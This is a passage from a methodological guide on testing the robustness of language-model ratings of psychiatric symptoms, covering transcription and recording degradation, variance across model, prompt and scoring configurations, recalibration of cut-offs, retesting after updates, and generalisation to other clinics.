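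An evaluator can find out where a rating goes wrong by giving the model three versions of each interview: a hand-corrected transcript, an automatic transcript of the clear recording, and an automatic transcript of a degraded recording. Suppose the model detects delusions in 45, 42 and 34 of the 50 patients who have them. The five misses with the hand-corrected transcript are the rating model's own errors. Speech recognition adds three misses, and the poor recording adds another eight. Lenz and colleagues used only hand-corrected transcripts, so their reported accuracy of 72% for GPT-5.1 does not reflect errors from speech recognition.

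The evaluator should also sort transcription errors by type. *Using HIPAA (Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act)–Compliant Transcription Services* compared three services on research interviews with 47 people with mental health conditions and 18 without, and analysed which categories of words the services omitted or added. For an MSE model, useful categories would be negations, symptom words, references to other people, times, and fillers.

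Whole missing passages are easier to detect automatically. *Using automated syllable counting to detect missing information in speech transcripts* proposes checking transcripts by counting syllables. If the recording contains about 400 syllables and the transcript only 290, something is probably missing. A clinic could keep running this check after the test and send suspicious transcripts to a person. The check would not detect a word replaced by another of similar length.

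### Background noise, poor video and missing channels

The same article lists conditions that affect automatic transcripts, including the speaker's volume and articulation, background noise, the distance to the microphone, the recording equipment and the limited frequency range of telephone calls. An evaluator can vary each of these to test whether the ratings change. The most realistic test is to record one interview with two microphones at once, for example one on the table and one across the room. If that is impossible, the evaluator can mix recorded ward noise into a clear recording.

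Testers should add noise at several strengths, such as signal-to-noise ratios of 20, 10 and 0 decibels. The speech has 100 times the power of the noise at 20 decibels, ten times at 10 decibels, and equal power at 0 decibels. Clinicians listen to each version and mark where they can no longer understand the patient. Up to that point, the model's ratings of what the patient said should stay the same. Beyond it, the model should return "not assessable", and a confident rating of "absent" for a symptom counts as a failure.

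Models that also measure the voice need a further check, because background noise and distance from the microphone can change the measured loudness, pitch and pauses even when every word is clear. The sound of a fan, for example, might keep the software from detecting pauses, making a patient's slow speech look normal. The evaluator should compare these measurements across recordings as well as the final ratings, since a large shift in pause length is a warning even if no rating has changed yet.

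Faults in a video can imitate or hide symptoms. A model could mistake a face frozen by a bad connection for blunted affect. A low frame rate can hide restless hands, and a camera that shows only the head cannot record a restless leg. Useful perturbations include freezing sections of the video, dimming the picture, covering part of the face, lowering the frame rate, and adding a delay between picture and sound. Clinicians should rate the degraded video without having seen the original, because they would otherwise remember the patient's expression.

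The last test removes a channel completely. *Multimodal Machine Learning in Mental Health* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) states that combining text, sound, video and bodily signals makes models more robust when one of them is noisy or missing. This is plausible where the channels contain the same information. For example, a patient's low mood may be audible as well as visible, so a model can still rate it if the camera fails, but no other channel can replace video for rating motor restlessness.

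An evaluator therefore needs to list, for each item, the channels that can supply evidence, and then remove them one at a time.

| Item | Without video | Without sound | Without both, transcript only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations, as the patient reports them | No change | No change if a transcript exists | No change |
| Slowed speech | No change | Not assessable, unless the transcript marks pauses | Not assessable, unless the transcript marks pauses |
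| Blunted affect | May become not assessable | May become not assessable | Not assessable |
| Motor restlessness | Not assessable | No change | Not assessable |

The evaluator also has to know how the software represents a missing channel. Some programs replace it with zeros or average values, which the model may process as real measurements. A black screen, a missing file and a camera pointed at the wall can therefore produce three different ratings, although none of them shows the patient's movements.

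Suitable recordings are scarce. In the survey by Al Sahili and colleagues, only six of the public datasets contain video, sound and text together, and schizophrenia and other psychotic disorders are largely absent. Developers can use these datasets to test how a model rates depression or stress when a channel is missing, but they have little material on the disorders in which blunted affect and incoherence matter most. To test ratings of those signs, a clinic will probably have to record its own interviews, with the patients' consent, and degrade copies of the recordings.

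## How to test the choice of model, prompt and scoring

After the tests with altered interviews, an evaluator keeps the interviews fixed and varies the configuration, which consists of the model, prompt, answer format, scoring rule and software. The measuring instrument is this whole configuration, not the model alone, and each choice in it can change the result.

Even the scoring rule can decide whether a patient screens positive. Suppose a questionnaire covers eight symptoms of depression, each scored from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), and a total of 10 or more is a positive screen. Before a language model writes an answer, it calculates a probability for each option. For one patient, it gives these probabilities for every symptom:

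| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 35% | 15% | 25% | 25% |

If the software uses the most likely answer, each symptom scores 0 and the total is 0. If it uses the expected value, each symptom scores 0.15 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.4, and the total is 11.2. The patient screens negative under the first rule and positive under the second, although the model, prompt and transcript are the same. This example is extreme, but a product description may not mention the scoring rule.

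### The test

1. List the choices that a competent developer could reasonably have made, before looking at any results.
2. Combine them. Three models, two wordings, two answer formats and two scoring rules make 24 configurations.
3. Run every configuration on the same interviews and convert each score into the decision the clinic would make.
4. For each patient, calculate how often two configurations disagree, and average this over all patients.
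5. Report the average together with the range of patients flagged, the sensitivity and the specificity.

If 6 of the 24 configurations flag a patient and 18 do not, then 108 (6 × 18) of the 276 possible pairs disagree, or 39%. Step 4 needs no reference ratings and step 5 can reuse the existing ones, so the test takes computing time but little of the clinicians' time.

The list of configurations in step 1 largely determines how much disagreement the test finds. Including a prompt that nobody would use in a clinic inflates the disagreement, and dropping configurations after seeing their results understates it.

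### Results from 880 configurations

Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, ran this test on 189 interviews. An animated on-screen interviewer, controlled by a person in another room, spoke with adults who had already filled in the PHQ-8 self-report questionnaire described above. Fifty-seven participants (30%) scored 10 or more on the questionnaire.

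Lin combined 11 openly available models with five prompt wordings and two versions of the transcript, one with only the participant's words and one with the whole conversation. For each combination, the model either rated the eight symptoms (in three answer formats, with two scoring rules) or gave one total (with two scoring rules). This makes 11 × 5 × 2 × (6 + 2) = 880 configurations.

Lin fixed the analysis code in advance and later applied it once to 86 new interviews from the same laboratory. These interviews were conducted by a fully automatic interviewer and transcribed automatically. The transcripts contained only the participants' words, which halved the number of configurations to 440.

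The table shows the chance that two randomly chosen configurations make opposite decisions about a participant.

| Configurations | Number in first set | 189 interviews | 86 new interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 880 | 44% | 43% |
| AUC of at least 0.70 | 540 | 40% | 40% |
| One fixed configuration per model | 11 | 32% | 32% |
| Conventional choices only | 44 | 31% | 30% |

The conventional choices are to use the questionnaire's own instruction or ask the model to rate as a psychiatrist, have it answer in digits, take expected values, and sum the eight symptoms. Lin chose these configurations without regard to their accuracy, so 31% is probably the best guide to what a careful clinic would face.

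No participant received the same screening result from all 880 configurations. One person with a PHQ-8 score of 5, well below the cut-off, screened positive with half of them. Among the 75 configurations whose AUC, sensitivity and specificity all reached 0.70, disagreement fell to 12%. Part of this drop was inevitable, because configurations that closely match the same questionnaire must also resemble one another. Even so, 53% of participants screened positive with some of these 75 configurations and negative with others.

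The licence for the interviews required Lin to process them locally, which limited the study to open models with up to 21 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Today's leading commercial models may disagree less. Lin also read the answer probabilities without letting the models reason first. Larger models ranked participants better, but their results still depended on the other choices. For Qwen2.5 14B, one of the two best models, AUC ranged from 0.78 to 0.88 across its 80 configurations, and the share of participants flagged ranged from 1% to 82%.

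Lin compared the scores with a self-report questionnaire, so the study cannot show whether any configuration rated an MSE item correctly. It also cannot show whether clinicians would have agreed with one another more than the configurations did, because no clinicians rated the transcripts. The finding that the configurations disagreed does not depend on the questionnaire.

### From variance components to dependability

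Lin used generalizability theory, which Cronbach, Gleser and colleagues (1972) set out in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, to find out where the differences in scores came from. The theory divides measurement error among its sources, such as raters and tasks, as Hass, Rivera and Silvia (2018) explain in *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking*. Older methods treat this error as a single quantity. Generalizability theory can also divide it among models and prompts.

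Suppose two configurations score three patients.

| | Configuration A | Configuration B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Patient 2 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| Patient 3 | 12 | 16 | 14 |
| Average | 8 | 14 | 11 |

The evaluator estimates three variance components:

- **Interaction.** If configuration B simply scored everyone six points higher than A, patient 1 would have 8 + 8 − 11 = 5 points with A. The actual score is 4, a deviation of −1. The six deviations are −1, 1, 0, 0, 1 and −1. Their squares add up to 4, and dividing by (3 − 1) × (2 − 1) = 2 gives a variance of 2.
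- **Patients.** The variance of the patients' averages (8, 11 and 14) is 9. Because each average covers two scores, it still includes half of the interaction variance, so the patients' own component is 9 − 1 = 8.
- **Configurations.** The variance of the two configurations' averages (8 and 14) is 18. Each covers three scores, so the component is 18 − 2/3 = 17.3.

If each configuration scores each patient only once, evaluators cannot separate random error from the interaction between patient and configuration. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), which applies the method to software that marks essays, therefore treats the two as one component. Small samples can produce negative variance estimates, which evaluators usually set to zero.

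The dependability coefficient is the patients' share of the total variance:

dependability = patients ÷ (patients + configurations + interaction) = 8 ÷ 27.3 = 0.29

The related generalizability coefficient ignores constant gaps, like the consistency form of the ICC, and so leaves out the configurations' component. Here it is 8 ÷ (8 + 2) = 0.80. Hass and colleagues describe values above 0.80 as excellent for either coefficient. The two configurations therefore rank patients well, but a clinic with a fixed cut-off needs the dependability coefficient, which is poor. Averaging over several configurations divides the error by their number, so using ten would raise dependability to 8 ÷ (8 + 1.93) = 0.81.

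Lin's analysis covers the 330 configurations that sum the expected values of the eight symptoms.

| Source of variance | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.94 | 30.0% |
| Model × answer format | 3.65 | 15.8% |
| Stable differences between participants | 2.44 | 10.5% |
| Participant × model | 1.87 | 8.1% |
| Wording | 1.78 | 7.7% |
| Answer format | 1.36 | 5.9% |
| All other sources | 5.08 | 22.0% |

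The choice of model explained almost three times as much variance as stable differences between participants. In the new interviews, model choice explained 26.2% of the variance and participant differences explained 13.0%. The dependability of a single configuration was 0.11 (2.44 ÷ 23.12). Averaging over all the models, wordings, answer formats and transcript versions raised dependability only to 0.55, although the generalizability coefficient reached 0.85.

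These shares depend on the configurations tested. When Lin left out one developer's models at a time, the ratio of model variance to participant variance ranged from 1.9 to 6.3. The influence of the prompt also varies between studies. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) compared three families of prompts and found that they accounted for little of the variance. An evaluator therefore has to estimate the variance components for the clinic's own task.

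### Why AUC cannot detect an offset

The offset is the average amount by which a configuration rates too high or too low. A constant offset doesn't change the order of the patients, so it doesn't change the AUC, just as halving the probabilities didn't in the ten-case example. But if the offset adds five points to every score, a patient with a true score of 6 gets 11, which is above the cut-off of 10.

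Lin compared typical configurations of two models with nearly the same AUC. The table shows their results scaled to 100 people, 30 of whom screen positive on the questionnaire.

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| People flagged | 24 | 80 |
| Correctly flagged | 16 | 29 |
| Missed | 14 | 1 |
| False alarms | 8 | 51 |

A clinic comparing these models by AUC would see no difference, yet one misses almost half of the people it should find and the other flags most healthy people for further assessment. Across all configurations, the offset explained 91% of the variation in the share of people flagged. Some of this relationship arises because both figures are calculated from the same scores. For configurations near the middle of the range, each extra point of offset meant that about 13 more people per 100 were flagged.

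Rank correlations also do not reveal an offset between two sets of scores. In *The MADRS Pipeline*, Fodor, Ócsai and colleagues (2026), who work for the clinical-trial company Clario, report a correlation of 0.867 between their system's depression scores and those of expert reviewers, but the system could still score patients consistently higher or lower than the reviewers do. To detect an offset, an evaluator has to compare the average scores or count the patients on each side of the cut-off.

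Internal consistency, meaning how closely the eight symptom ratings go together, does not show how well a configuration performs either. It was high in Lin's study (median 0.91 out of 1) but had almost no relationship with AUC across configurations. A model's eight ratings can agree closely because they all reflect the same wrong overall assessment.

The problem also occurs with commercial models and clinicians' ratings. *Large Language Models for Distress Rating in Korean Psycho-Oncology Interviews* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) used one prompt with three models to rate 39 items in interviews with 101 cancer patients. Agreement with the psychiatrists was good, with ICCs of 0.82 to 0.87, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave significantly higher total scores than the psychiatrists did, while GPT-4o did not. All three models are now old. Where the models were clearly wrong, the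 most common reason was a misapplied severity threshold, which is a plausible cause of a consistent difference in total scores. Kim and colleagues chose their prompt in a pilot phase and did not vary it in the main evaluation, so the study cannot show how much another prompt would have changed the totals.

### How many patients are flagged, and which ones

Two configurations can disagree because one flags more patients or because they flag different ones. A short derivation separates the two. Call the shares of patients whom configurations A and B flag pA and pB. Both shares include the patients whom both flag, so subtracting one from the other leaves

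pA − pB = P(A only) − P(B only).

The configurations disagree about everyone whom exactly one of them flags:

P(A≠B) = P(A only) + P(B only).

The sum of two numbers equals the difference between them plus twice the smaller one. Therefore

P(A≠B) = |pA − pB| + 2 min{P(A only), P(B only)}.

The first term is the disagreement that unequal totals make unavoidable. The second is the disagreement beyond that.

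Lin reports that the two models flagged 24 and 80 of 100 people. For illustration, we can assume that the first model flagged two people whom the second did not.

| | Second flags | Second does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flags | 22 | 2 | 24 |
| First does not flag | 58 | 18 | 76 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The configurations reach different decisions for 60 people (58 + 2). The difference between their totals (80 − 24) accounts for 56 of these disagreements, but does not explain the other 4 (2 × 2).

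Lin's results had the same pattern. Of the 40% disagreement among configurations with an AUC of at least 0.70, 38 percentage points came from differences in how many people each configuration flagged, and about 2 came from the second term. The lenient configurations flagged many more people than the strict ones, including nearly everyone the strict ones flagged.

A configuration that flags 80% of people will include most of another's choices however it ranks them, so this overlap does not show that the configurations agree about who is most depressed. Lin therefore let each configuration select the same number of people, as a clinic with a fixed number of appointments would. The first term is then zero, but the configurations still made different decisions about 18% of participants. Out of 100 people, each would choose 30, and 9 of those 30 would not be among the other's choices.

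At the cut-off of 10, almost half of the disagreement involved participants with few or no symptoms, whereas with equal numbers it mainly involved those with at least mild symptoms.

The formula does not identify causes. Two configurations with the same ranking and the same average score can flag different numbers of cases if the scores from one are more widely spread.

### Reversed letters and different software

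Lin measured the effect of a single choice by comparing configurations that differed only in that choice. The table shows the median share of participants whose decision changed, first at the cut-off of 10 and then when each configuration selected the same number of participants.

| Change | At the cut-off | Equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Another model | 35% | 25% |
| One overall rating instead of a sum of symptoms | 24% | 15% |
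| Rating unmentioned symptoms as absent | 21% | 14% |
| Reversing the answer letters | 20% | 21% |
| Letters instead of digits | 13% | 15% |
| Whole conversation instead of the participant's words | 11% | 17% |
| Asking the model to rate as a psychiatrist | 7% | 8% |
| Most likely answer instead of expected value | 4% | Not tested |

Reversing the letters makes A stand for "nearly every day" instead of "not at all". The symptoms and the interview stay the same, so no decision should change. But the share of participants flagged changed by a median of 21 percentage points, and by 85 at most. The models may tend to choose certain letters regardless of what they stand for. Digits also gave a higher median AUC (0.78) than letters in the usual order (0.71) or reversed (0.66), so they are the safer default for models of this kind.

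An instruction to rate unmentioned symptoms as absent changes the scoring as well as the wording of the prompt. The PHQ-8 has no "not assessable" option, but in an MSE model this instruction would break the AMDP rule for items that the interview did not cover.

In the study by Lenz and colleagues, the effect of the AMDP definitions depended on the model. The effect of the answer format may also depend on the model, so an evaluator has to test answer formats on each model separately.

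A model with the same name can give different decisions when the software changes. Lin ran Qwen2.5 7B a second time with a different program and in a compressed version, which stores the parameters with less precision. A median of 21% of decisions changed, and up to 35% for some configurations. Because both changed at once, the comparison cannot show whether the compression or the program was responsible. Ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain the difference, because only one decision changed when Lin repeated 500 ratings with four models on unchanged software.

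A clinic without reference ratings could choose the configuration whose scores change least when the prompt is reworded. Lin tried this for each model. More stable configurations tended to be more accurate, but in the new interviews, the chosen configuration beat a simple default (the questionnaire's own wording, answers in digits, expected values) in only 5 of 11 models. Rewording the prompt can expose a fragile configuration, but the simple default is as good a starting point as any.

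### Recalibration with 40 local patients

If a configuration flags too many patients, a clinic can raise its cut-off. For example, if 12 of 40 local patients screen positive on the questionnaire, the clinic can set the cut-off at the twelfth-highest of the configuration's scores for those 40, so that the configuration also flags 12. Lin calls this matching the prevalence.

Lin tested this rule and four others by drawing 40 of the 189 participants at random, setting the cut-offs with them, and measuring the results on the other 149. The table shows averages over 200 such draws, for configurations that reached an AUC of 0.70 among the 40. Sensitivity and specificity are medians across configurations, so the accuracy shown cannot be calculated exactly from them.

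| Rule | Disagreement | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cut-off of 10 | 40% | 61% | 83% | 67% |
| Subtract the offset | 18% | 75% | 39% | 92% |
| Linear regression | 16% | 75% | 42% | 91% |
| Logistic regression | 17% | 75% | 45% | 89% |
| Match the prevalence | 20% | 75% | 56% | 84% |
| Keep at least 80% of positives | 27% | 68% | 78% | 68% |

Matching the prevalence halved the disagreement and raised accuracy by 14 percentage points. The typical error in the share of people flagged fell from 28 to 7 points. The new interviews gave similar results.

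Flagging nobody would already be right for 70% of these participants, so the gain in accuracy is less impressive than it looks. Sensitivity fell from 83% to 56%, so a clinic that worries most about missed cases might be worse off after recalibration. The last rule preserves more sensitivity but still misses more than a fifth of positive screens. The choice of rule depends on how many misses and false alarms a clinic can accept.

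After recalibration, two configurations still gave different decisions for one in five participants. Increasing the number of labelled participants from 20 to 80 only reduced disagreement from 22% to 20%. Recalibrating by moving the cut-off changes how many people a configuration flags, but not how it ranks them.

Lin also tested majority voting across configurations, which gave the right decision for 78% of participants, compared with 75% for a single recalibrated configuration. When the system decided only where at least 80% of configurations agreed, accuracy rose to 86%, but 29% of participants were left undecided. These included 21 of the 45 people with a positive screen and only 22 of the 104 without one. Requiring 80% agreement is therefore safe only if a clinician promptly assesses everyone left undecided.

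Corrections from one setting can fail in another. When Lin applied the offsets from the first set of interviews to the new ones, the median share flagged fell from 51% to 23%, although 34% of participants had screened positive. Cut-offs that matched the original prevalence transferred better and flagged 37%. Lin added the analyses of these five rules, voting and transfer after seeing the main results, so they need confirmation. A pre-registered prediction that 40 labels would at least halve the range of flagged shares failed because the range shrank only from 100 to 58 percentage points.

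Forty patients are too few to set a cut-off for rare MSE items. If 5% of patients have suicidal thoughts, a sample of 40 would include only about two such patients.

### LlaMADRS and its favourable results

Kebe, Girard and colleagues (2026) reached a more encouraging conclusion in *LLAMADRS*. They tested 25 open models, with up to 400 billion parameters, on 541 interviews with 277 psychiatric inpatients. Trained research assistants had rated ten symptoms from 0 to 6 on the Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS), for a total of up to 60. When the models rated each symptom separately and the software added the ratings, 21 of the 25 had an average error below six points, a level that Kebe and colleagues consider clinically acceptable. The best model's average error was 3.6 points.

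These results should be better than Lin's for two reasons. The research assistants conducted the interviews to complete the MADRS, so the transcripts cover the symptoms on the scale, whereas Lin's transcripts could omit some. Many of the models were also much larger than Lin's. Nine of Lin's 11 models had eight billion parameters or fewer, a size at which Kebe and colleagues found large errors too. Llama 3.1 8B, which both studies tested, ranked participants better than most of Lin's models but had one of the largest errors in LlaMADRS.

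But LlaMADRS tried far fewer configurations. Each model used one full prompt and produced the total score in two ways, either directly or as the sum of the symptom scores, which makes 50 configurations. Kebe and colleagues shortened the prompt for only one model, in versions with and without step-by-step reasoning. Removing the definitions and examples raised the average error per symptom from 0.88 to 1.15 points without reasoning, and from 0.89 to 0.97 with it. They also ran each model three times with different random seeds, which tests only repeatability.

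Even in these few configurations, the way the total was calculated made a large difference. Only 4 of the 25 stayed below six points of error when the models gave the total directly, compared with 21 when the software added up the symptom scores. Lin's results do not support adding as a general rule, because in 8 of 11 models that answered in digits, the sum gave higher scores than the direct total without ranking participants better.

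An average error also cannot show whether configurations agree. If one model rates every patient four points too high and another four points too low, both have an average error of four, but they differ by eight points on every patient. With a cut-off of 20, their ratings would fall on opposite sides of it for every patient with a true total from 16 to 23. LlaMADRS does not report how often its models disagreed about the same patient, though Kebe and colleagues could calculate this from their more than 400,000 predictions. Their study is good evidence that large models can rate depression from a structured interview with moderate error, but it does not show how much a patient's result depends on the configuration.

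### When to test again

Lin recommends treating a system as a new instrument after any change of model, numerical precision, software, transcription or wording. In Fodor and colleagues' system, one program transcribes the interview, GPT-4.1 sorts the transcript by symptom, a third model rates the symptoms, and a fourth checks the clinician's ratings. A new version of any of these can change the output, even if the product's name stays the same.

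A clinic can apply the rule as follows:

1. Record the exact version of every part, along with the prompt, answer format, scoring rule and cut-off.
2. Keep a fixed set of interviews with reference ratings, and do not let anyone use it to develop or tune the system.
3. Before a change goes live, run the old and new configurations on this set, and run the old one twice to measure its ordinary variation.
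4. Check the new configuration against the error limit for each item.
5. If it needs a new cut-off, set this with one group of patients and test it on another.

Suppose an update changes 12 of 300 ratings for delusions, ten from "absent" to "present" and two the other way. By the disagreement formula, the net rise in "present" ratings accounts for eight of the changes but not the other four. Clinicians should review all 12, and the clinic should reject the update if misses or false alarms now exceed their limits, even if overall accuracy has improved.

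Vendors that run a model on their own servers can change it without the clinic noticing, so the contract should require notice of every change and access to both versions during the test. The clinic can also rerun 30 stored interviews every week. If an update changes 20% of decisions, the chance that all 30 stay the same is about 0.1%, but that chance rises to 74% if the update changes only 1%, so the weekly check cannot replace the full test.

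Version changes also affect the follow-up of individual patients. If a patient scored 12 in March with the old configuration and 8 in June with the new one, the drop could come from the treatment or from the update. Before recording an improvement, the clinic should re-rate the March interview with the new configuration and compare the June score with that result.

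## How to test on other patients, clinics and languages

The tests so far changed the interview or the configuration but kept the same patients. A model that passes them may still fail in another clinic where the patients are older, the clinicians ask different questions or more people speak a dialect. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" when the patients or settings a model is used on differ from those it was built on.

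### Five tests, from weakest to strongest

Each of these tests splits the data into a training set, which the developer uses to build the model, and a test set. The test is stronger when the two sets have less in common.

| Test | How to divide the data | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | Assign notes or recordings at random | The model recognises patients from the training set |
| Split by patient | Keep all of a patient's material in one set | The model depends on one clinic's phrasing or equipment |
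| Held-out clinic | Train in some clinics and test in another | The model depends on the language or health system |
| Held-out country or language | Test in a country or language absent from the training set | Patients or record-keeping change later |
| Later time period | Freeze the model and test it on patients who arrive afterwards | Problems in clinics that took no part |

Test results from a later period at the clinic that supplied the training data give little evidence of how well a model will perform elsewhere. The most demanding test therefore uses a frozen model on new patients at a new clinic.

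To test a model in a new language, an evaluator needs both translated transcripts and interviews conducted in that language. Bilingual clinicians check the translations, which change only the language. The new interviews also change the patients, their culture and the style of questioning, and clinicians who speak the language have to rate them. If the model does well on the translations but badly on the new interviews, the language itself is probably not the problem.

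Any split between training and test data is harder to verify with large language models, because outsiders rarely know which texts the developer used for training. Those texts may include published cases. Unpublished interviews recorded after the model's release avoid this problem, provided nobody uses them to refine the prompt.

### How leaks between the two sets inflate results

Suppose 100 patients have five notes each, and a developer randomly assigns 80% of the 500 notes to the training set and the rest to the test set. For any note in the test set, the chance that the patient's other four notes are also there is about 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, so almost every test patient also has notes in the training set. The model can score well by recognising a patient's job or home town and repeating the earlier rating, which won't work for a new patient.

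Recordings can leak even more information between training and test sets when they are cut into overlapping segments. In *Automated voice- and text-based classification of neuropsychiatric conditions in a multidiagnostic setting*, Hansen, Rocca and colleagues (2023) used five-second segments of speech that started one second apart, so neighbouring segments shared four seconds of sound. A random split would have put nearly identical segments in both sets, so the team kept all of each participant's segments in one set.

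Information can also leak when no patient is in both the training and test sets. Cearns, Hahn and Baune demonstrated this in *Recommendations and future directions for supervised machine learning in psychiatry* (2019), using artificial data on 500 cases with 3,000 features, only 10 of which were related to the outcome. When they selected the most predictive features from all 500 cases and tested a model by cross-validation (training on nine-tenths of the cases and testing on the rest, ten times over), the AUC was 0.999. When they repeated the selection within each training portion, it was 0.502, no better than chance. With thousands of features, some match the outcome by coincidence. Selecting features from all the cases favours those that also happen to match it in the test cases, which inflates the AUC.

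A team can make the same mistake with an MSE model if it uses all its interviews to choose the voice measurements, the prompt or the cut-off. Cearns and colleagues recommend that journals review the code, and a hospital can ask to review a vendor's code too.

In one analysis, larger studies of schizophrenia reported lower accuracy than smaller ones (a correlation of −0.34), although more data should improve a model. One explanation is that small samples often come from a single site and contain similar patients. A very high accuracy in a small study is therefore a reason to check how the team divided the data.

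### Clear cases and healthy volunteers

A model can also look better than it is because the comparison is too easy. Hansen and colleagues recorded 420 Danish adults, 67 with depression, 106 with schizophrenia, 46 with autism and 201 healthy, as they described short animations of moving shapes. Some models only distinguished one diagnosis from matched healthy volunteers, while others chose among all four groups. The table shows the range of F1 scores for the best models.

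| Diagnosis | Against healthy volunteers | Among all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Autism | 0.54–0.75 | 0.35–0.44 |
| Depression | 0.67–0.92 | 0.57–0.75 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.71–0.83 | 0.15–0.66 |

Hansen and colleagues suggest that the models in the easier task may have detected general differences between patients and healthy people. This is plausible because the disorders share features. For example, pitch varies less in both depression and schizophrenia.

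However, part of the drop comes from how the F1 score is calculated. The test set contained six people with each diagnosis. The models had to distinguish them from six volunteers in the easier task and from 30 other people in the harder one. A model with a sensitivity and specificity of 80% would have an F1 score of 0.80 in the first case and 0.57 in the second, because testing more people without the diagnosis produces more false alarms. Sensitivity and specificity would have been easier to compare, though six people per diagnosis are too few to estimate either precisely.

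These models predict diagnoses rather than MSE items. The title of Aarhus University's *Voice and speech patterns reveal psychiatric symptoms, but possibly not diagnoses* suggests that symptoms may be the better target, but an MSE model also needs testing on patients who are hard to tell apart. For example, a test of blunted affect should include patients who are quiet because they are depressed, tired or sedated.

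### RobIn and its twelve stress tests

An early attempt to simulate other clinics used MSE findings as the input. For *RobIn*, Organisciak, Shum and colleagues (2022) collected the case files of 151 patients at Lagos University Teaching Hospital in Nigeria, 97 with schizophrenia and 54 with other illnesses. A neural network, also called RobIn, used 31 attributes to predict whether the psychiatrists had diagnosed schizophrenia. The attributes included speech, mood, affect, form and content of thought, perception, insight and judgement, as well as the patient's history. RobIn is therefore a diagnostic model that depends on a clinician to do the MSE.

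RobIn's accuracy was 98% in tenfold cross-validation and 86% when the team trained it on half the patients and tested it on the other half. The team repeated the half-and-half test 25 times and used the result, an AUC of 0.861, as the baseline for the stress tests. In these, the team added random noise to the test data, erased values, or did both, each at four strengths set by the variance of the noise, the share of values erased, or both.

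| Strength | Noise | Erased values | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | Very little loss | Sharp drop | Curve only |
| 1/5 | AUC falls by 0.088 | Curve only | Curve only |
| 1/3 | Curve only | Curve only | AUC falls by 0.232, to 0.629 |
| 1/2 | AUC falls by 0.218, to 0.643 | AUC close to 0.5 | Curve only |

"Curve only" marks results that the article plots without stating the number. Organisciak and colleagues compared models by AUC because accuracy was misleading. As the data got worse, several competing models diagnosed schizophrenia in almost everyone, and diagnosing everyone would be right for 64% of this sample.

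The noise poorly imitates disagreement between clinicians. The software gave each category an arbitrary number and scaled them to between 0 and 1. Even the weakest noise had a standard deviation of 0.32, about a third of that range, and could turn "blunt" affect into a value between two unrelated categories. A more realistic test would swap findings that clinicians confuse, such as "blunt" and "restricted".

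RobIn was the most robust of the seven models compared, and the article calls it the "most suitable for real-world deployment". That ranking does not make its AUC of 0.63 good enough for a clinic. All the patients came from one hospital, and the psychiatrists who diagnosed them had seen the same findings the models used. The twelve tests can show that a model is fragile, but finding out whether RobIn works at a second hospital requires data from that hospital.

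### Results from other sites

Richter, Emden and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of clinical prediction models in mental health*, did test a model elsewhere. They trained it on 366 inpatients with depression who had taken part in research in Münster, Germany. They kept five of 76 variables: general functioning, extraversion, neuroticism, emotional abuse in childhood and physical complaints. The model used these to predict patients' own ratings of how severe their depression was, so it did not produce MSE items either.

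In nine other samples, the correlation between predicted and actual severity averaged 0.60. It was highest (0.73) among routine inpatients at the same hospital and lowest (0.48) in a general population sample, for which only two of the five variables were available. When the team used the model to predict severity after treatment, the correlation fell to 0.50 overall and to 0.20 in one outpatient clinic. This last test reassessed patients already in the study, so it does not replace a test on patients from a later period.

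Richter and colleagues convert the correlation of 0.60 into "an accuracy of 80%" with the formula 50 + 50 × 0.60. This figure only illustrates the strength of the correlation; they did not classify patients to obtain it. The correlation is also unaffected by a constant offset.

The team also trained models to identify patients who remained severely depressed after treatment, leaving out one site at a time for testing. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.66 overall but ranged from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.86, so staff at the worst site could not rely on the overall figure. The samples also relied on volunteers and excluded more severely ill people, such as patients in closed wards.

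Other studies show how much results depend on the difference between the two settings. *Predicting Undesired Treatment Outcomes With Machine Learning in Mental Health Care* compared three Dutch care organisations, and *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* compared patients in a first episode of psychosis with patients who had established schizophrenia. *Lifestyle predictors of depression and anxiety during COVID-19* applied a model from Spain in Brazil, and *Identifying Adolescents at Risk for Depression* applied one from Brazil in New Zealand and Britain. None of the four studies predicted mental state examination items.

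| Study | Prediction | Original setting | Other setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Predicting Undesired Treatment Outcomes With Machine Learning in Mental Health Care* | Treatment outcome | AUC 0.77–0.80 | AUC 0.77–0.80 |
| *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* | Remission after three months | Balanced accuracy 62–69% | Balanced accuracy 64–66% |
| *Lifestyle predictors of depression and anxiety during COVID-19* | Depression at screening | Balanced accuracy 79% | Balanced accuracy 76% |
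| *Identifying Adolescents at Risk for Depression* | Depressive disorder three years later | AUC 0.76–0.79 | AUC 0.63 and 0.59 |

The share of alarms that were correct rose from 49% in Spain to 78% in Brazil, mainly because depression was more common in the Brazilian sample.

A model can fail elsewhere for reasons other than a difference in patients. Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025) point out in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* that a model with too many predictors for its number of training cases also generalises badly. An evaluator who sees a drop in performance should therefore test the model on new patients from the original clinic before attributing the drop to the new clinic.

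### When the interviewer's questions reveal the answer

A model may fail in a new clinic because it relied on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but isn't evidence of the patient's mental state. The best-studied example comes from DAIC-WOZ, a set of 189 depression interviews that Lin and Weber and colleagues also used. Their animated interviewer, Ellie, can say 191 phrases.

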